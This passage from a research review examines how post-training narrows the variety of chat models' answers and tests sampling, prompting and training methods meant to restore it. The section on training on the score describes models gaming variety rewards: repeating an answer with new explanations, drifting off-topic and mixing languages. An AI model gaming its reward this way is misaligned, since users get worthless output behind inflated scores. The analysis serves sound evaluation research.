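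The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the base model's variety but solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Reinforcement learning therefore need not reduce variety much, but this result provides little evidence about the effect of training on people's preferences, which RL-Zero omits.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* also measured each stage after the base model on Infinity-Chat's 100 test prompts. These are the average similarities among 50 answers from the same checkpoint:

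| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The paper takes these figures as evidence that supervised fine-tuning had already made the answers highly similar. That is plausible for OLMo but doubtful for Tülu, because Tülu's scores after supervised fine-tuning are close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers with different ideas, and nearly all of the later rise came with preference optimisation.

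Yet preference optimisation hardly changed the entropy of Tülu's one-word answers in the Census. It may have made Tülu's longer answers more alike in format, length and tone, which would raise their embedding similarity but could not affect a one-word answer. Sorting the longer answers by their ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues did for metaphors, would test this.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames preference optimisation for the loss of variety in chat models. Liu drew ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and counted the questions on which all ten were essentially the same, judging by shared word pairs. For Mistral 7B, the base model for the chat model Zephyr, the share was 0.0%. It rose to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after preference optimisation. This measure misses partial losses of variety, such as a drop from eight different answers to two. Users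 may also want identical answers to a factual question.

Liu's second measure, the average uncertainty about each next word, is more sensitive and shows the same pattern. Preference optimisation accounts for about 70% of its total fall. But the finished Tülu 3 model collapsed in this way on only 0.5% of questions, and Liu concludes that the severity of the collapse depends on the training recipe.

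Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) compare post-training to crystallisation in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*. In Parikh's summary of their account, supervised fine-tuning fixes the model on a pattern already present in the base model, and preference training then settles it within that pattern. The Census results fit this account well. Tülu's longer answers and Zephyr's factual ones fit it less well, because preference optimisation changed them more. No single stage is responsible for the loss of variety in every model, and which stage appears responsible also depends on whether a study measures word choices, embeddings or probabilities.

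### The effect of chat formatting

Chat software wraps each request in a template, a set of markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Chat models are trained on text in this format, but researchers usually give base models plain text. A typical comparison therefore changes both the model and the prompt format.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models nine tasks, such as finishing a story or recommending a book, and changed only the format, using the full template once and a bare instruction once. The bare instruction produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama 3 8B, the average embedding distance between endings to the same short story doubled without the template, from 0.19 to 0.38. The researchers also requested 1,024 random news headlines in each format. The headlines were overwhelmingly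 about science with the template, but covered sport, health and politics without it.

Yun and colleagues tried replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones or with plain "user" and "assistant" labels. On the tasks they tested, the answers were still less varied than with a bare instruction, though the effect was smaller than with the full template. Anything resembling a conversation can apparently trigger the narrower behaviour learned in post-training. The greeting that made base models repetitive may work in a similar way, since it resembles the start of an assistant's reply.

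Removing the template also lowered the scores of a small Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, from 39% to 24% on grade-school maths and from 31% to 16% on following instructions. Some of the extra variety is therefore probably error. However, when they fine-tuned the same base model on the same instructions without any chat markers, its answers were more varied than those of the model trained with the template on eight of the nine tasks, and it scored 44% on the maths and 31% on following instructions. This suggests that a model can learn to follow instructions without losing as much variety, although the test involved only one small model.

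Part of the reported gap between base and chat models may therefore come from formatting. Yun and colleagues measured variety only in chat models, so their results don't show how large that part is.

### Counting only acceptable answers

A base model may look varied because many of its answers are wrong or off task. Suppose a base model and a chat model each answer "Name one capital city in Africa" ten times, with these invented results:

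- **Base model:** Nairobi, Cairo, Lagos, Casablanca, Johannesburg, Mombasa, Timbuktu, "Name one capital city in Asia", "Question 2" and "Africa has 54 countries".
- **Chat model:** Nairobi five times, Cairo three times, Accra once and Dakar once.

Only the base model's first two answers are acceptable. The next five are cities but not capitals, and the last three aren't answers.

| | Base model | Chat model |
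|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 10 | 4 |
| Acceptable answers | 2 | 10 |
| Different acceptable answers | 2 | 4 |
| Different acceptable answers as a share of acceptable ones | 100% | 40% |

The base model scores higher on raw variety, by 10 to 4, but the chat model leads by 4 to 2 when only acceptable answers count. A user who wants a list of capitals from ten attempts is therefore better off with the chat model. The last row favours the base model again. If a program could easily discard bad answers, someone could keep sampling the base model and might end up with a longer list.

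Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found the same pattern in real programs. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified a program's input but not what it should do, and had each model generate 32 programs per task. They counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. They counted two valid programs as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test.

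By this measure, post-trained models produced more variety than their base models, and models with preference training produced more than those with only supervised fine-tuning. Among valid programs alone, though, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than the fine-tuned ones. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

The validity test is lenient, since a program that always returns zero would pass. The formula that Shypula and colleagues use for pairs also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so broken programs can raise a model's score. A model with half its programs broken and the other half identical would score the same as one whose programs all work and split evenly between two behaviours.

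Preference-trained models had a similar advantage on 100 story prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini rated both the quality of the stories and their similarity. This result depends heavily on how much weight the score gives to quality. The score for a pair of stories multiplies their difference by both quality ratings. If a base model's stories rate 0.5 and a chat model's rate 0.9, the chat model scores higher even if its stories differ only a third as much. A chat model acting as judge may also give higher ratings to the style of other chat models.

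To separate errors from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable answers. On tasks that require following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on maths, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. Removing mistakes therefore explains most of the loss on programming problems but less than half of it on the other tasks. It can't explain the loss of variety in the random numbers, because nearly all of the base model's replies there were usable.

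Creative writing has no such check, and users are most likely to want variety there. On story prompts, the OLMo base model's 16 answers were about as varied as seven completely different ones, while the final Think and Instruct models' answers were about as varied as two or three. A chat model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

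In Shypula and colleagues' tests, larger models generally produced more programs that were both valid and different from one another. NoveltyBench found the opposite pattern when it counted distinct answers from chat models. Smaller models did better per parameter, and those with around 500 million parameters were often the most efficient. This result is almost guaranteed, because efficiency was calculated by dividing the share of programs that were both valid and different, which can't exceed 1, by the number of parameters. A 70B model can't beat a 0.5B model if the small model's share is above 0.007. Small models could still be the cheaper way to produce many different programs, but that depends on whether they keep finding new ones after the first 32 attempts.

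## Prompting, sampling and training to obtain more varied answers

On many tasks, chat models give less varied answers than their base models. Researchers have tried to reverse this by changing the sampling method, the wording of prompts, or what training rewards. These attempts also test the benchmarks, because a higher variety score means little if the answers get worse or a different measure shows no gain.

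### The min-p test

Min-p sampling removes every candidate word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. Jiang and colleagues set the fraction at one tenth, so the cutoff is 0.05 when the top word has a probability of 0.5, and 0.09 when it has a probability of 0.9. The cutoff is higher when the model is more confident, which helps keep text coherent at high temperatures. Jiang and colleagues therefore raised the temperature from 1 to 2 and turned off top-p sampling.

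They report that 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. The chart beside these figures shows averages for each combination of model and prompt, so "pairs" may be a mistake. If so, the matching figures under the ordinary settings are 92% and 79%, and the new settings reduced repetition noticeably but left most of it.

The first version of the paper concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues make three objections:

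- The failure of one sampling method says nothing about other sampling methods or about prompting.
- The paper doesn't show that any change in training reduces repetition.
- Min-p may not increase variety at all, in which case its failure is uninformative.

The last objection relies on earlier work by Schaeffer and two co-authors, who reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected. They found that the original analysis left out a third of the scores, and that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality, variety or the balance between them.

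In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) gave three small chat models prompts from NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat at a temperature of 0.7. Gemini 3 Flash then rated the variety of each set of ten answers from 1 to 5. Min-p lowered the average rating for all three models on both benchmarks, which makes sense because at a fixed temperature it can only remove possible next tokens. Any extra variety in Jiang and colleagues' test probably came from the higher temperature.

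In their October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues call sampling methods "an important part of the solution" and training "another crucial component". They still favour training because it would preserve variety by default, whereas users have to choose sampling settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that companies can reword requests or add system prompts without involving the user.

### Five ways to reword a request

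Schaeffer and colleagues also tested prompting directly, using their 15 models and 12 metaphor topics. They compared the plain request for a metaphor with five rewordings:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity
- an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery
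- an instruction to think of the metaphor most language models would produce, then take a different approach

All five prompts increased variety as measured by embeddings. The poet prompt was the most effective, raising the average dissimilarity (one minus cosine similarity) across all models' answers from 0.341 to 0.443. Longer answers can't explain this increase, since the poet prompt's answers were about a quarter shorter than the ordinary ones.

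The rewordings did less to increase the differences between models than the differences among one model's repeated answers. Measured by average dissimilarity, the models' typical answers became slightly more similar under four of the five rewordings, although two other embedding measures showed modest increases in difference. The rewordings would therefore help a user who switches models less than one who asks the same model again.

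Claude Fable 5 grouped 100 answers per topic by idea for the plain request, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor. The most common idea's share fell from 39% of answers with the plain request to 18% with the poet prompt and 20% with the instruction. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0 with either prompt, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

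This count misses rarer ideas, because an idea counted only if at least ten of the 100 answers shared it. If a prompt produced 100 metaphors with 100 different ideas, the count would be zero. With the rewordings, the share of answers that fitted no counted idea rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of those answers may contain new ideas and others may just be muddled, but Schaeffer and colleagues' test can't distinguish the two because it did not measure quality. The drop in the most common idea's share is firmer evidence, because that share also fell among the answers that did fit a counted idea, from 48% to about 35%.

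### Several answers at once, or several instructions

Verbalized Sampling, a technique from 2025, prompts a model to write several answers in one reply and give a probability for each. As with regeneration, the model's context includes its earlier answers when it writes the next one.

Chen and colleagues compared this technique with their own, which prepares ten system prompts and picks one at random for each answer. A language model proposes candidate prompts and keeps revising the most promising ones, which is why Chen and colleagues call the process evolution. A program measures how much each candidate changes the chat model's word probabilities and rejects candidates that lead to poor answers. It then fills the set of ten by repeatedly adding the remaining candidate that differs most from the closest prompt already chosen.

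The table averages Gemini's ratings over the three chat models: Qwen3-1.7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | NoveltyBench: variety | NoveltyBench: quality | Infinity-Chat: variety | Infinity-Chat: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1.86 | 4.21 | 1.58 | 4.21 |
| Min-p | 1.67 | 4.23 | 1.43 | 4.23 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.94 | 3.59 | 2.36 | 2.82 |
| Asking again in the same conversation | 3.19 | 3.49 | 2.99 | 3.41 |
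| Ten system prompts, not evolved | 3.44 | 3.86 | 2.53 | 3.96 |
| Ten evolved system prompts | 3.50 | 3.79 | 3.77 | 3.50 |

Every method that clearly increased variety also lowered quality. Verbalized Sampling had the worst trade-off. On Infinity-Chat, its quality score fell below 3, the score for a competent answer. But none of the three models tested has more than about 8 billion parameters, and small models may struggle to write several good answers and their probabilities in a single reply. These results don't show how well the technique works with larger models.

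On NoveltyBench, evolved system prompts did almost no better than ten that a language model wrote without any search. Zhang and colleagues had found that a single system prompt asking for unique answers barely helped. Using several probably works better because separate conversations start from different instructions. On Infinity-Chat, evolving the prompts raised variety from 2.53 to 3.77 but reduced quality by almost half a point.

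The evolved prompts also worked on larger models. When Chen and colleagues used the ten prompts found with Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-32B, variety on Infinity-Chat rose by 1.28 points and quality fell by only 0.11. A company could therefore save money by searching for prompts with a small model and then using them on a larger one.

### Rewarding answers for being different

A common form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If the score reflects only quality, this tends to favour a single answer.

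Li and colleagues multiply each answer's quality score $q_i$ by the share of the other answers in its group that their classifier considers different:

$$r_i = q_i \times \frac{\text{number of other answers that differ from answer } i}{n-1}$$

Suppose two of four answers recommend the same car and have a quality score of 9, while the other two recommend different cars and have a quality score of 7. Each matching answer earns 9 × 2/3 = 6, and each of the others earns 7. Training would then favour the two less common recommendations, although they scored lower on quality.

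The table shows the results for two Llama models. "Distinct answers" is NoveltyBench's count, and "distinct word sequences" is the share of four-word sequences that don't repeat. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers with a reference model's. Diverse Preference Optimisation, an earlier method, trains a model to prefer the most unusual of its good answers to the most ordinary of its poor ones.

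| Model and training | Distinct answers | Distinct word sequences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Diverse Preference Optimisation | 4.34 | 94.1% | 43.5% |
| Quality × difference | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| Quality reward only | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality × difference | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

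Training the 8B model on quality alone cut the count by more than half, while the combined reward kept it slightly above its starting level. The combined reward clearly raised the count for the 70B model, which was much more repetitive to begin with.

The quality results are encouraging because GPT-4o played no part in the training reward. Li and colleagues suggest that answers also improved because the model explored more widely during training. The share of distinct word sequences is weaker evidence of a gain in variety, because it rose when the 70B model was trained on quality alone, even though the model's count of distinct answers fell.

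*Creative Preference Optimization* applies preference optimisation to pairs of human-written answers that raters had scored for creativity. A pair has more influence on training if its preferred answer scores highly on measures such as novelty, surprise, quality or distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained several versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with different combinations of these measures.

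On NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts, the paper's models scored higher on novelty than existing chat models such as GPT-4o. A model trained only to imitate good answers, without the preference stage, scored higher on quality. Some versions of the paper's models also used NoveltyBench's own reward model to weight the training pairs, so their quality scores are not fully independent of their training.

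The researchers also tested their models with people, in 320 blind comparisons on a sentence-completion task. The version weighted for novelty, variety and surprise beat all four models it faced, including GPT-4o. But the comparisons covered 20 pairings of models, or about 16 each, and participants judged which answer was more creative, not whether a model's answers varied. The researchers also noticed that the trained models were more likely to write unsafe or toxic text, even when nobody had asked for it.

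### Numbered roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers by numbered role, using system prompts as plain as "You are role 1". For each request, the model answers once in each of six roles. Each answer earns a reward for quality. If it is good enough compared with the original model's answers to that prompt, it earns a second reward for its embedding distance from the closest of the other five answers. Because only the closest answer counts, one odd reply can't raise the rewards of five similar ones. Without an assigned role, the model is supposed to behave normally.

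The table shows scores before and after training. The discriminator is a separate program that was trained on judgements of whether two texts imply each other, and it predicts whether two answers differ.

| Model | Infinity-Chat: distance | Infinity-Chat: discriminator | NoveltyBench: distance | NoveltyBench: discriminator | NoveltyBench: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.13 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.47 | 0.22 → 0.47 | 0.49 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
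| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.14 → 0.91 | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.26 → 0.80 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 → 0.37 | 0.41 → 0.44 | 0.31 → 0.39 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 4.80 → 6.17 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 0.54 → 0.50 | 4.14 → 2.70 |

Embedding distance, the kind of measure the training rewards, rose in every case. The discriminator's scores rose much less, and fell for GLM-4-9B on NoveltyBench. Quality on NoveltyBench improved in two cases and dropped sharply in the other two.

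The paper also reports higher quality on Infinity-Chat, but the figures it gives for this are accuracy scores on general tests of areas such as maths and knowledge. The model was given no role in those tests, so the scores show that training preserved its other abilities but don't measure the quality of its varied answers.

In one printed example, the original Qwen3-8B was asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, and it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, which is clearly better for anyone who wants suggestions. But four of them were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The model seems to have varied its answers partly by choosing similar titles, and some of these books fit the request much less obviously than the original answer.

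### Training on the measure that gives the score

Any automatic measure of variety makes mistakes. An ordinary model's answers trigger these mistakes more or less by accident, but when the measure is used as the reward in training, answers that exploit a mistake are reinforced too. Suppose a classifier treats two recommendations of the RAV4 as different when they give different reasons. A model could then raise its score by recommending the RAV4 every time and giving new reasons.

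Li and colleagues note this kind of behaviour in their model, which varies the explanation when it repeats a simple answer, such as a random number or an animal. A new explanation for the same random number is worthless to the user. If their classifier counts such answers as different, part of the reported gain isn't real. NoveltyBench's classifier could make the same mistake, because the two share labels.

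*Forty Shades of Blue* partly checks Li and colleagues' results by repeating their training on Qwen3-8B and using other measures. With Li and colleagues' choice of training prompts, embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the discriminator's score fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.48, and quality fell from 4.58 to 4.00. With a different mix of training prompts, all three rose. Embedding distance therefore increased on another model too, but the other measures gave inconsistent results. The researchers were testing a rival to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully.

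Their own method has a similar problem with embeddings. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B reached an average distance of 0.91 on Infinity-Chat, or an average cosine similarity of only 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found about 0.11 for answers to different prompts. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different embedding models. But good answers to one request should at least share a topic, so some of these answers had probably drifted away from the question. The researchers also had to penalise the model for mixing languages, because this sometimes raised its reward for variety.

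This risk is lower for the evolved system prompts because the search used differences in word probabilities and one judge of quality, while the final evaluation used embeddings, word overlap and a different judge.

### Reliable measures that only partly agree

Chen and colleagues also tested how well three kinds of measure agree: Gemini's ratings, embedding distance and word overlap. They compared average scores for 60 combinations of chat model, task and method, then scores for 5,809 individual sets of ten answers.

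| Measures of variety | Correlation across the 60 averages | Correlation across individual sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and embeddings | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Gemini and word overlap | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Embeddings and word overlap | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Random noise can't explain why these correlations are so far below 1. When Chen and colleagues split the prompts into random halves, each measure gave nearly the same results on both halves. From this they estimated reliabilities of at least 0.98 for the full set of prompts. Noise limits the correlation between two measures $a$ and $b$ to

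$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}_a \times \text{reliability}_b}$$

which is about 0.98 here. The three measures must therefore capture partly different things. Even so, when they ranked the methods for one chat model on one task, any two measures put about eight out of ten pairs of methods in the same order. A large gain will usually show up on all three, but a small one may depend on the choice of measure.

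Reliability here means only that the same judge gives consistent results. Chen and colleagues had five language models rate the answers Qwen3-1.7B gave on Infinity-Chat with the evolved prompts. The judges agreed much less about variety (0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about quality (0.59). Gemini gave the highest variety ratings, on average 1.16 points above GPT-5.4's, so its 3.77 for these answers would be about 2.6 by GPT-5.4's standard. GPT-5.4 might also have rated ordinary sampling lower, but the judges were compared only on the evolved prompts, so the size of the improvement under another judge is unknown.

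## Whether a higher variety score means a better or more creative model

Chat models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning tend to vary their answers less. Schapiro and colleagues compared variety scores with results on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. The correlation was −0.59 for variety on Infinity-Chat's prompts and −0.32 for NoveltyBench's utility score, which also rewards quality.

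Both correlations come from small sets of mostly older models, 21 for Infinity-Chat and about 30 for NoveltyBench. Neither set includes a GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 model. A few very weak models also strongly affect the results. In the scores that Schapiro and colleagues list, removing Gemma 2 2B alone shrinks the NoveltyBench correlation to about −0.13. Removing Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, the two weakest models in the Infinity-Chat set, brings the Infinity-Chat correlation to around −0.35.

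The Infinity-Chat scores are also approximate. Jiang and colleagues published only how each model's results were distributed across ten similarity bands, so Schapiro and colleagues assigned every result the midpoint of its band and averaged them. The resulting scores range only from 0.11 to 0.23, and each could be off by up to 0.05. The data support a weak tendency for more capable models to vary their answers less, but not a precise estimate of its strength.

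### Tests of creativity

Psychologists have short word tests that they use to assess creativity, and researchers now often give them to language models. To find out whether the results predict anything useful, Schapiro and colleagues gave 55 chat models four of these tests:

- **Divergent Association Task:** name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible.
- **Conditional Divergent Association Task:** do the same, but with nouns that all relate to a cue word, such as "rock".
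- **Parallel Association Chain Evaluation:** write chains of 20 words, each suggested by the word before it.
- **Remote Associates Test:** find the one word that goes with three others, such as "ice" for "cream", "skate" and "water".

The Divergent Association Task has a simple scoring rule. A program turns each of the $n$ words into an embedding $w_i$ and averages the distances between all pairs:

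$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\right)$$

The table shows how the four tests correlated with the two variety scores and with three benchmarks of creative writing.

| Test | Infinity-Chat variety | NoveltyBench utility | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.49 to 0.76 |
| Conditional Divergent Association | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 to 0.29 |
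| Association chains | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Remote Associates | −0.24 | −0.02 | 0.44 to 0.62 |

None of the correlations with variety is statistically significant. With only 25 to 27 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The conditional task's correlation with NoveltyBench utility was 0.41 at one temperature setting, but this was the one significant result among 24 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

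Scores on the Divergent Association Task, which asks a model to name unrelated words, predicted creative writing even after Schapiro and colleagues controlled for MMLU-Pro scores. A model's score is therefore some evidence of how good its stories are, but little evidence of whether they will differ from one another.

The word tests are themselves doubtful measures of creativity, so this doesn't prove that varied models are uncreative. Part of the evidence for the Divergent Association Task is its correlation with an older test of thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. Scores on that older test correlate at only about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements. A program can also score highly on the Divergent Association Task without any creativity. Schapiro and colleagues wrote one that starts with a random noun and keeps adding the noun least similar to those already on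 the list. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the language models and 78.4 for people.

GPT-5.4 had the highest Divergent Association score of the 55 models, yet 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1 contained the word "quasar". Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fifth and used "justice" in all 40. Repetition doesn't lower the score, because the program scores each list on its own, so a model would score highest by repeating its best list every time. But a good score doesn't require repetition. Cohere's Command R+ came 14th and used 351 different words in its 40 lists, compared with 98 for GPT-5.4.

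Schapiro and colleagues also gave the task to five base models and the chat models made from them. The average score rose from 77.4 for the base models to 81.4 for the chat models, while the average number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. The chat version of Llama 3.2 3B was the most extreme case, using just 13 different words and putting "basket" in every list. Yet it gave the fourth most varied answers of the 20 models on NoveltyBench, so variety on one kind of prompt appears to be a poor predictor of variety on another. The task asked for a JSON list, which may have reduced the variety, because Parikh found that JSON makes answers more uniform.

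### Many answers in one conversation

GPT-5.4 can name ten unrelated things within one list and still repeat itself from list to list. A benchmark that shows a model its earlier answers may therefore rank models very differently from one that uses separate conversations. *AidanBench* (2024), by McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues, is a benchmark of this kind. Its original version worked as follows:

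1. The program asks an open-ended question, such as how one might use a brick and a blanket, and requests a single brief sentence.
2. GPT-4o mini rates the answer's coherence and plausibility from 1 to 10. A rating of 3 or lower ends the question.
3. An embedding model compares the answer with every earlier one. If the answer is too similar to any of them, the question ends.
4. Otherwise, the program adds the answer to a list and asks the question again, with the whole list in the prompt and an instruction to give a new answer.

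An answer's novelty depends on the earlier answer that it most resembles:

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \max_i \cos(e_{\text{new}}, e_i)$$

The first answer earns 1 point, and each later answer earns points equal to its novelty, which is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier answer. If the next three answers have highest similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, they earn 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points, bringing the total to 2.2. If the fifth answer has a similarity of 0.93 to an earlier one, its novelty is 0.07, which is below the minimum of 0.1, so the question ends there. The model's final score is the sum over all questions.

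Scores from a later version of AidanBench aren't comparable with these. That version uses OpenAI's o1-mini as the judge, raises the minimum novelty to 0.15 and counts valid answers instead of adding up their novelty, according to SourcePulse's *AidanBench* page, an entry in a directory of software projects. The model in the example would score 4 under that version.

The original AidanBench program ran models at a temperature of 0 by default, so answers changed because the list of earlier answers in the prompt kept growing, not because of random sampling. A model that recommends the RAV4 in every fresh conversation would have a distinct-10 of 1 on NoveltyBench but could still do very well on AidanBench. Besides a model's supply of ideas, AidanBench tests its ability to follow the instruction and keep track of a long list.

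The first published results show that a model that repeats itself across conversations can still list many answers within one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second on AidanBench, although it gave the fewest different answers of all 20 models on NoveltyBench. GPT-4o scored below GPT-4o mini on AidanBench but above it on NoveltyBench. The two tests may have used different releases of these models.

Stronger models did not reliably do better. Mistral Large 2 came first, 25% ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores had a correlation of only 0.19 with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their replies. McLaughlin and colleagues also report a weak correlation with existing benchmarks. These results cover models from 2024.

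Under AidanBench's original similarity limit, a model could probably earn credit several times for rewording one idea. An answer counted as new even if its similarity to an earlier one was nearly 0.9. On Infinity-Chat, pairs of answers that both compared time to a river had similarity scores between 0.69 and 0.86. The two benchmarks used different embedding models, so the scores aren't exactly comparable.

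*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate sampling with having a model write all its answers in one pass or one at a time with the earlier ones in view. Both alternatives let the model take its other answers into account, and both gave more variety than separate sampling at similar quality. However, the paper measured variety in wording and in the flow of computation, so its result doesn't show that the answers contained more ideas.

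### How much variety a prompt calls for

When a model is asked to roll a 20-sided die, the right amount of variety is known exactly and is less than the maximum. Ten fair rolls are all different only about 7% of the time, so a model that never repeated a number would get a perfect distinct-10 score but simulate the die badly.

A car recommendation has no such target. Zhang and colleagues concede that a single user may want a consistent answer. But a million buyers who each ask once may be better off if the model spreads its recommendations across several equally good cars.

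More variety is usually welcome in short stories as long as the stories stay good, but deciding what counts as variety is harder. Zhang and colleagues treat two stories with the same plot and different character names as equivalent. A reader might also want a different setting, narrator or mood.

Jain and colleagues argue that a benchmark should define variety separately for each kind of task. They distinguish eight:

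| Kind of task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | One Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | The roll of a six-sided die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, but not the result |
| Practical problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
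| Encyclopedia-style question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Elements such as plot, genre and setting |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

To check these definitions, they compared two groups of eleven annotators who judged the same pairs of answers. The first group, whose verdicts had tested NoveltyBench's classifier, worked without the definitions, while the second saw the definition for each task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90, so the definitions mostly match people's own sense of what counts as different. Annotators without the definitions agreed least on creative writing (74%), where users are most likely to want variety.

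Jain and colleagues then put the definitions into prompts. For example, for a maths problem, they told the model that there is one correct answer and asked for a different way of reaching it. They compared this approach with general requests for different or diverse answers, collecting five responses to each of 344 prompts.

On questions with one correct answer, the general requests and higher temperatures each led to an average of about two different answers, at least one of which must be wrong. With the specific prompts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently gave a single answer. On maths problems, the general requests failed to produce different methods, while the specific prompts produced two or three.

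This approach only works if the model classifies the task correctly. The commercial models did so for about 85% of prompts, but the open-weight models did so for only about 50%. If a model misclassifies a factual question as a creative one, its varied answers could include made-up history.

NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat can't detect that kind of harm, because they consist almost entirely of open-ended prompts. A change that raises a model's score on both could also make the model answer factual questions inconsistently.

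Jain and colleagues also question whether raising variety has to lower quality. When they measured GPT-4o's variety by vocabulary and its quality with a reward model, methods that raised variety lowered quality a lot. The loss nearly disappeared when they used their own definitions of variety and had language models grade quality against a checklist for each prompt. But they changed both measures at once, so it's unclear which change mattered. The checklist grades also run only from 1 to 5, which may be too coarse to detect a small loss. The loss in quality was more noticeable for the open-weight models.

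### Varying more than people do

When a model stands in for a group of people, as when researchers use one to simulate survey respondents, the right amount of variety is the group's own. A model can then vary its answers too much as well as too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's share, then

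$$C(p) = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio $R$ above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, which Skobelev and colleagues call mode collapse. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers are more spread out than people's, which they call over-dispersion.

Suppose that 50% of people agree with a statement, 30% disagree and 20% are undecided. Two randomly chosen people then give the same answer 38% of the time. The table compares four imaginary models with this group.

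| Agree / disagree / undecided | Chance that two answers match | R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 2.63 |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 38% | 1.00 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 33% | 0.88 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 38% | 1.00 |

The model with the even split has the most variety but overstates how many people are undecided. The model in the last row has the same amount of variety as the group but still misrepresents it, because it swaps the shares for "agree" and "undecided". Matching a population therefore requires matching its amount of variety, but that alone is not enough.

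Skobelev and colleagues prove that the amount of variety must come right if the whole distribution does:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \leq \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The term under the root, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit people's answers, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Supervised fine-tuning on people's answers is meant to reduce it. With too little data, the model's answers can end up either more or less spread out than people's. Random differences between training runs raise $C(q)$ on average, but a model that starts with too little probability on people's favourite answers can still be over-dispersed.

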